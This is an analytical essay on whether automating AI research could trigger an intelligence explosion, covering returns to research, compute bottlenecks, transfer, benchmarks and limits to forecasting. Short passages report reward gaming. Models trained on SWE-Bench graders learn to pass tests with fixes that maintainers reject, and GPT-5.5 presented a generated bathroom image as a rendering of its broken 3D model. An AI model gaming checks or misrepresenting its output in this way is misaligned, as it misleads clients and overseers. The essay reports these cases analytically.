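Most of the evidence on AI's share of AI research comes from the companies themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, bring much of it together. Their group includes academics as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The latest figures are:

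| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
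| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by internal coding agents | Up a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 |

The companies report all of these figures themselves and choose what to measure. The figures also differ in how closely they relate to research progress. Writing 80% of the code doesn't mean doing 80% of the research, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code may not make eight times as many discoveries.

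The 26% figure is closest to the input the model requires. If it were a share of working time, and AI cut that time to nothing, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the total gain could be larger. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

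AI's research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

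### When AI does all the research

Self-sustaining acceleration gets easier to achieve as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues consider a case where AI does all AI research and the amount of computing stays fixed. If new algorithms halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so e × c equals 1, compared with about 0.6 on today's rough numbers, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration reduces to r > 1.

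The automated research workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. That makes the capacity equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, Chan and colleagues estimate between 2 million and 200 million, assuming expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones.

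For r they rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Small differences in r compound, because each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r) if researchers don't duplicate one another's work (p = 1). The table shows the result of ten doublings, which make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use.

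| Return to research, r | Change in growth rate per doubling | Pace after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −26% | About 20 times slower | 20 years |
| 1 | None | Unchanged | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | +12% | About 3 times faster | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | +39% | About 27 times faster | 1.3 years |

In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. They use averages across the three fields, p = 1.40 and d = 1.01. A p of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which is hard to believe because researchers partly repeat one another's work. The result doesn't depend heavily on this choice, since with p at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

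It depends much more on r, whose 90% ranges for the three fields are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields.

The central estimates may be too high because they come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also don't allow for the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

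In the equation, every improvement also speeds up research immediately. At r = 1.9, the tenth doubling would take about a week, but the largest training runs can last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes theoretically how the time between rounds of research affects the loop. The equation also breaks down at the extreme, where it gives infinite progress in finite time, and it may not hold for a research workforce of many millions.

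### More copies or better ones

In the equation for full automation, doubling efficiency has the same effect whether it produces twice as many AI researchers or better ones. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is unrealistic, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the leading researcher behind OpenAI's original GPT models.

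Tadepalli instead applies the task model to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing produces on those tasks. Whichever improves more slowly limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more AI researchers who can do only the same tasks, so the tasks left to humans limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them.

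Capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and acceleration requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.2, from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. For efficiency, the return is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.5. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of cases.

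Much of this uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is similarly sensitive to this rate, and crosses the threshold when yearly efficiency growth rises from threefold to tenfold.

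An experiment at METR illustrates why more AI labour of the same quality may not be enough. Researchers gave AI agents growing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains from running more agents currently run out fast. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they provide little evidence about how quickly better agents would stop finding improvements.

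Tadepalli's 49% also leaves out training compute and experimental compute. It is the chance of acceleration if neither becomes a bottleneck, and both might.

### Whether research labour can replace computing

A company with twenty million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips could think a great deal about each experiment but couldn't run many more experiments. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if this elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, and algorithms could improve explosively only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, human researchers alone could have started the explosion, which Whitfill and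 Wu find fairly implausible.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices, because as computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per employee.

A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.6% rise in companies' research computing per employee. Taken at face value, this implies that labour and computing are strong substitutes.

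But researchers may need experiments of a certain size, not just more computing, because a trick that works on a tiny model can fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of each company's latest models. Computing got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises usually can't easily replace it. On this measure the elasticity is −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour and experiments are almost perfect complements.

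The same spending data therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress needs computing or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have better data for the simple version, but they note that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, which in fact changed completely. That seems to me a good reason to take the bottleneck seriously.

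The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The error wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was. The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls from 2.6 to 0.9 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, which puts it just below the level at which labour can fully replace computing.

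Better experimental design could still get around the bottleneck. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed reduction in experiment size raises the ceiling only once. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from small ones to keep raising it. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible, since researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases.

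### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Better algorithms may also help less if training compute stays fixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that efficiency has improved much faster for large models than for small ones. In pretraining, it rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but has only a modest advantage in small ones.

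The usual calculation treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could mislead with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips, so automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that the developer can't yet use.

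If holding compute fixed would leave only the small-scale gains of 1.5-fold a year, the return to research in the earlier calibration would fall from 1 to about 0.37. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 42% instead of 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. A company that did not expect more chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that do more with the same computing power, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress cannot show how much such a company would find, because the leading companies have never had to look.

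### The wider loops through chips, data and revenue

In practice, computing power won't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where advances in one help research in others. Better AI can design better chips, and better chips make AI research more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

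Two feedback loops can together make progress accelerate even when neither could alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises new software progress by 0.7% and new chip progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises new chip progress by 0.7% and new software progress by 0.4%. Alone, each sector would slow down, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, new progress in each rises by 1.1%, so both accelerate. The same reasoning applies to more sectors with unequal effects, where progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these elasticities exceeds 1.

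In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. A real economy can't produce infinite output, but the simulation suggests that a little automation outside software has a large effect once the feedback loops reinforce each other. By their own figures, however, AI companies are still far from fully automating software research. Fast enough automation would overcome the remaining bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good evidence on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

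Revenue can drive a similar loop within a single company. A more capable model earns more, and the company spends the money on chips and data for the next one. Adding this loop to Cunningham and colleagues' calibration makes acceleration much easier to reach. The research loop supplies about 0.56 of the required 1, so the revenue loop has to supply the other 0.44. With c at 6.5, revenue would have to grow about 7% for each ECI point, which would triple it over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8.

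AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which looks like enough, but some of that growth came from more people adopting AI and would have happened without better models. The calculation also assumes that a company's chips and data eventually grow in proportion to its revenue, and that buying more of them doesn't raise their price. Investors currently pay for most of the expansion, so it depends on AI's expected earnings as well as its current ones.

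More spending may not buy enough data either. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers, but in biology the data may have to come from slow, expensive experiments.

The loop through the whole economy is much weaker so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years.

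## When progress in AI research does not spread to other work

A company could train an AI system that is excellent at improving algorithms but no better than its predecessor at running a warehouse or settling an insurance claim. AI research would then speed up while most other work continued at its old pace. Calculations of how AI might speed up its own development usually leave out this possibility. They use a single number for capability, which implies that a model that gets better at AI research also gets better at everything else, and so raises output across the economy. How likely the gap is depends on how general AI's skills are, and people use the word "general" in at least three senses.

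### Breadth, transfer and reliability

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Transfer is how much learning one task improves a system's performance on others. Reliability here means how consistently a system works in settings unlike those it was trained in.

AI companies can pay to train a model on many tasks without making it better at tasks outside that training. Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI models, describes each exercise as a week's work for an engineer, aimed at one thing a leading model gets wrong. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, infers from this that models mostly get good at what they practise. A model trained on ten thousand such exercises might do ten thousand things and still be poor at the next one. Reliability is a separate problem from breadth, since even a self-driving taxi, which does only one job, has to do it in traffic it has never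 seen before.

In the task model of the economy, the breadth of AI's abilities determines the share of tasks it can take over today. Transfer determines how quickly progress in AI research reaches the remaining tasks. Reliability determines whether a firm still needs a person to check AI's work. A firm that still needs this check has automated only part of the task.

### When algorithms accelerate and output does not

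Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Algorithms can therefore accelerate even if broad capability, which raises economic output, stays weak. In the research equation g = R^p / A^d, the condition for this is

p·e·c − d > 0

which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × e × c > 1, in another form. Here e and c refer only to narrow capability. The left-hand side is the percentage change in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1%.

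Output depends on the passthrough, the percentage rise in broad capability that follows a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability speeds up only if

p·e·c − d + s > 0

where s is the percentage change in the passthrough for each 1% rise in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call s a superelasticity, because it is the elasticity of an elasticity. It is negative if each further improvement in algorithms does less for ordinary work than the one before.

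A low passthrough from algorithmic efficiency to broad capability cannot stop an acceleration on its own. If a 1% improvement in efficiency always raised broad capability by 0.1%, capability would grow a tenth as fast as efficiency, but its growth rate would still double whenever the growth rate of efficiency doubled. To keep output from accelerating, the passthrough would have to keep falling fast enough to offset the acceleration in algorithms.

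If p·e·c − d is 0.5, s is −0.8 and the passthrough starts at 1, each doubling of efficiency makes algorithms improve about 41% faster but cuts the passthrough by 43%.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Passthrough | Growth rate of broad capability | Level of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
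| 1,024 | 32 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

Algorithms become a thousand times better and improve 32 times as fast as at the start, but broad capability never exceeds about 3.5 times its original level. If output is proportional to broad capability, it has the same limit. If s were −0.3 instead, the growth of broad capability would speed up by about 15% with each doubling.

Nobody has measured s for the work that makes up most of the economy. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero, because scores have risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, across many orders of magnitude. But the index combines benchmarks, which people write for work they know how to score, so the passthrough could hold steady on that work and fall elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this might happen if ordinary scaling is enough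 to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which there is too little data.

Progress can also fail to spread within AI research itself. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each responsible for half the computing cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further progress then depends on the process that AI has not improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with new model architectures, which cost much more to check.

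### Why checkable work improves fastest

Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. If scoring takes a minute, a thousand computers can score 1.4 million attempts a day. But a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun that year with a different plan to compare the results.

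AI has advanced so quickly in programming and mathematics in large part because software can check the results, by running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof line by line. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an acceleration confined to such areas might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

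Even a quick check can measure the wrong thing. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test in which AI repairs software. A model trained against those graders would learn to produce solutions that pass, and part of its apparent progress would be worthless to the maintainers.

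*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes this problem in AI research. Agents are already useful for lowering a single number, such as a model's error on text it has not seen. But people do not always find a model with lower error more productive to use, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the model's existing skills. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the final stage of training comes from the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that automated searches for better model designs, which caused excitement between 2017 and 2022, never changed his job. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because those programs searched through options that people had laid out, while today's agents can read a paper and write the code to test it.

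### Practice that only the world can supply

Reed makes the fullest case that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Reed argues that a system needs practice to become good at most things, and that AI companies have nothing for it to practise on in most cases. Programming is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself. The internet mostly has advice and commentary about closing an investment deal or running a large company. Reed compares training on that material to training AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games.

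Reed argues that the usual answer, that AI will learn to make do with less data, doesn't help when the relevant data does not exist, because even a thousandfold improvement in learning from examples is useless with no examples. He also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, since automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated negotiation or election resembled a real one without access to the real thing. Some of the information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers may not know whether they will want a product until it is on sale.

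If so, AI gets better at most kinds of work only by doing them for customers who are willing to share the results. Systems developed in a data centre cut off from the economy would keep scoring higher on tests without becoming more useful. Reed still thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to come through long, laborious deployment.

The argument is strongest for work whose success depends on what other people want, such as marketing or politics. It is weaker for designing a gearbox, because whether a gearbox works depends on physics, much of which engineers already simulate. The claim that the data does not exist is also too strong in places. Firms hold decades of emails, drawings, accounts and revision histories, many of which record people doing the work, though AI companies would have to persuade firms to share them. People also learn to run companies after seeing very few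 from the inside, by drawing on other experience. Much therefore depends on how well AI can apply what it learns from some tasks to others, and Reed's evidence on this is indirect. He reasons that if reinforcement learning on some tasks greatly improved performance on others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Electric motors, for example, took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests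 but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Reed argues that AI will not become capable until people deploy it, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will hold back from deploying it until it has proved itself. If both views are right, people may avoid using AI in a field because it is unreliable, which would keep it from improving there. Self-driving car companies got past this problem by paying people for years to sit behind the wheel and take over when the software failed. In lower-stakes work, such as drafting letters, users can check the output and fix mistakes themselves with very little effort.

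Ege Erdil, who with Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even, also doubts that most of the economic gains will come from AI research. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, he and Matthew Barnett argue that research explains less of economic growth than people tend to assume, and that automating ordinary labour would bring larger gains. They add that researchers do much besides reasoning, so a system able to do their whole job could probably do most other jobs as well. If so, full automation of research should arrive fairly close to broad automation, without a long period in which only research accelerates. The argument applies better to biology than to AI research, nearly all of which happens on computers and could be automated years before laboratory work.

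### How narrow progress could spread

A narrow system might discover a general way of learning. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while working to raise benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating itself after release. An AI using this algorithm could learn an insurance office's work on the job, as a new employee does. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could find such an algorithm, since they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good one from a bad one. But they could test an algorithm on games, programming languages and branches of mathematics that were new to it, and measure how fast it learned each one. Success there would be much better evidence of transfer than high scores on familiar tests, though it would not guarantee that the algorithm could learn to manage people.

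AI may not need much transfer if companies can make training exercises cheaply. At one engineer-week each, ten thousand exercises would take two hundred engineers about a year, which is a small expense for a leading AI company. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design them. But for much of the economy, engineers cannot yet write the part of the exercise that grades the work, and this limits the approach more than labour costs do.

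In Cunningham and colleagues' wider model, deploying more capable AI raises output, the extra activity generates data, and the data makes AI more capable. Reed accepts that deployment would supply the missing data, and suggests that AI companies might take over whole industries one at a time to get it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly this would happen, which will depend on how soon the results of each kind of work become clear. In customer service, it is clear within minutes whether an agent has solved a problem. But after a million conversations about pension planning, an AI company would know which advice users liked and very little about which advice was right.

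### Scores on real paid work

The best measure of breadth so far comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

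At the launch in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The success rate thus doubled about every three months. If the odds of success kept rising at the same pace, agents would complete half the projects by early 2027.

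Some of the rise came from giving the newer models more resources. The original agents had a budget of $30 a project. The newer models had a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each worked with a second agent that criticised its drafts until they improved. But Opus 4.8, with the $50 limit, still scored 8.3%, more than three times the best score at launch. The score also counts only work that a client would accept, so steady gains in quality can produce a sudden rise when work that was nearly good enough crosses that threshold.

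Center for AI Safety researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which they adjusted until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents are still poor at operating. An AI company that used this judge to train its models would reward some of the same faults. However, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a company choose between them.

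AI agents' success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Agents finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours, but failed at short jobs such as transcribing the notes in a recording or testing a real-time game. METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That assumption works in programming but fits freelance work badly. This weakens Bayesian Investor's forecast of capable robots, which extends METR's trend to physical tasks.

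Fable 5 scores much higher when software can check the result. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Fable 5 met 48.6% of the objectives without breaking any rules, three times its success rate on freelance projects. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the office test counts objectives and the freelance test counts whole projects. The best model passes 45.9% of the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which have checkable outcomes and come from 55 sub-industries.

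Agents are also getting better at operating ordinary software, a weakness that held them back on freelance projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Even an AI with a perfect score on these tests would leave much work to humans. The freelance projects exclude physical labour, work that needs conversation with the client, and anything whose results take a long time to judge. Professionals also spend much of their day working out what the brief should be. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of several such benchmarks for Epoch AI, concludes that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs.

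### From more code to finished software

AI has advanced most in programming, which therefore provides early evidence of how much gains in one task carry through to the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table gives the combined effect of the three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

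| Stage of work | Activity after adopting all three tools, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The gains from AI coding shrink at every stage because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. With an elasticity this low, even unlimited free code would raise the number of releases only up to a limit.

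Their figures also give a rough indication that the passthrough from code to releases is very low but did not fall between two generations of AI coding tools. Code completion raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, so each 1% more code went with about 0.08% more releases. The agents that work alongside programmers raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%, or about 0.09% for each 1%. Lines of code are a poor stand-in for algorithmic efficiency, so these figures are weak evidence about the value of s. They do suggest that people may mistake a low passthrough for a falling one.

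Users have seen even less of the gain. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces, and more of them attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

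The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimates depend on how well the comparison group matches them. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI saves the most work. Releases also vary in size, from a spelling correction to a year's improvements. These problems could change the size of the gap between code and releases, but probably not enough to eliminate it.

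AI's record in AI research is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues review test results from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, so they don't show how much of a research project AI could do alone. Cunningham and colleagues also cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in judging which ideas are worth pursuing and in carrying them out.

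### Robots in unfamiliar places

Physical work is the hardest test of reliability because no two kitchens or building sites are the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that haven't been set up for them. It names self-driving vehicles as a notable exception, since they are now in mass use and have promising early safety records.

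The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested this kind of generality in 2025 with a model called π0.5, which controlled a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Its performance improved as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about a hundred, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. So a robot can learn to work in an unfamiliar home if people have first collected data in many others. But the experiment varied the homes much more than the jobs. It tested how reliably the robot could do jobs like putting dishes in a sink in a new home, and did not show whether a robot with that ability would be any faster at learning a different job, such as repairing the sink.

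No benchmark like the Remote Labor Index tracks physical work, using the same paid jobs and human judges from year to year. Agents' success on freelance projects rose about sixfold in eight months, but researchers have no comparable measure of progress in plumbing, nursing or construction.

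## How far performance can still rise and what the rise is worth

An AI agent that completed every project in the Remote Labor Index would score 100%. A later agent might do better work in half the time, but it couldn't score higher. Researchers call such a test saturated. Saturation is weak evidence about headroom, the gap between present performance and the best possible, because performance on a task can still improve a lot after test scores reach their maximum.

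*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why a task may leave little room for improvement. People may already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw. Or the task may have a low ceiling because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. People already get almost all the benefit of the first kind of task, but they will continue to suffer the consequences of failure at the second.

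Unlike a hard limit, diminishing returns leave room for improvement, but each gain takes more resources than the last. If every halving of an AI model's errors takes ten times as much computing, three halvings take a thousand times as much, and the developer may well stop there. Cheaper chips would start progress again, which they can't do at a hard limit such as perfect play in tic-tac-toe.

Even when AI performance has little room left to rise, the rise can be worth a lot. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and any mistake spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs correctly. At 99.9% it finishes 90%, although its accuracy on each step has risen by less than one percentage point.

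Human performance is a poor guide to how far performance can rise. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. He retells a case in which a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant did not know that the fire was in the basement, or even that the house had one. But the flames had barely reacted to water, and the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. To a novice, the collapse would have looked like unforeseeable bad luck.

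People develop this kind of skill only where they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a classification by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon see the result. A parole officer may wait years for it, and never learns how the prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved. Poor performance in such a field could mean that little improvement is possible, or only that people get too little feedback to improve. AI could get more feedback by learning from thousands of officers' cases at once, though it would still have no results for prisoners who weren't released.

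### Chaos and the weather

Heninger and Johnson base their case for low ceilings on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially, so that a forecast soon loses most of the information it started with. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After t days,

error = starting error × 2^(t/2)

The forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. Instruments a thousand times more precise reduce the starting error a thousandfold, but the error doubles every two days, so after ten doublings, or 20 days, it is back to about where it started (2^10 is about a thousand). A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days, so a millionfold improvement extends the forecast by 40 days.

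Intelligence cannot completely remove the starting error, because every instrument has finite precision, every theory is approximate, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Heninger and Johnson estimate that present simulations are useful for about ten days, after which the historical average for the date is a better forecast.

The limit may be stricter than steady doubling implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster in small weather features than in large ones. A thunderstorm can change completely within an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from the second-largest features to the largest, and each step down to features half the size takes 0.63 times as long, the ratio from standard turbulence theory. The total is 5 + 3.2 + 2 + … days, which never exceeds about 13.5. Better instruments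 let a forecast start from smaller features, but each extra step extends the forecast by less, first by days, then hours, then minutes. This reasoning is the basis for the common claim that nobody will ever forecast daily weather more than about two weeks ahead.

Weather models that learn from past data instead of solving physical equations have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts made with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until each forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't be used to predict future weather because it requires knowing that weather already. But if the adjustments had only corrected measurement errors, the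 result would suggest that better measurements could extend forecasts well past two weeks.

There are good reasons to doubt that. The same adjustments helped a second learned model, Pangu-Weather, much less, so some of them probably made up for faults in GraphCast itself. Selz and Craig (2023) also found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models, so it can't be used to test a limit that depends on that growth. The two-week figure therefore remains the better-supported estimate for day-to-day weather, though it rests on theory and simulation and nobody has proved it.

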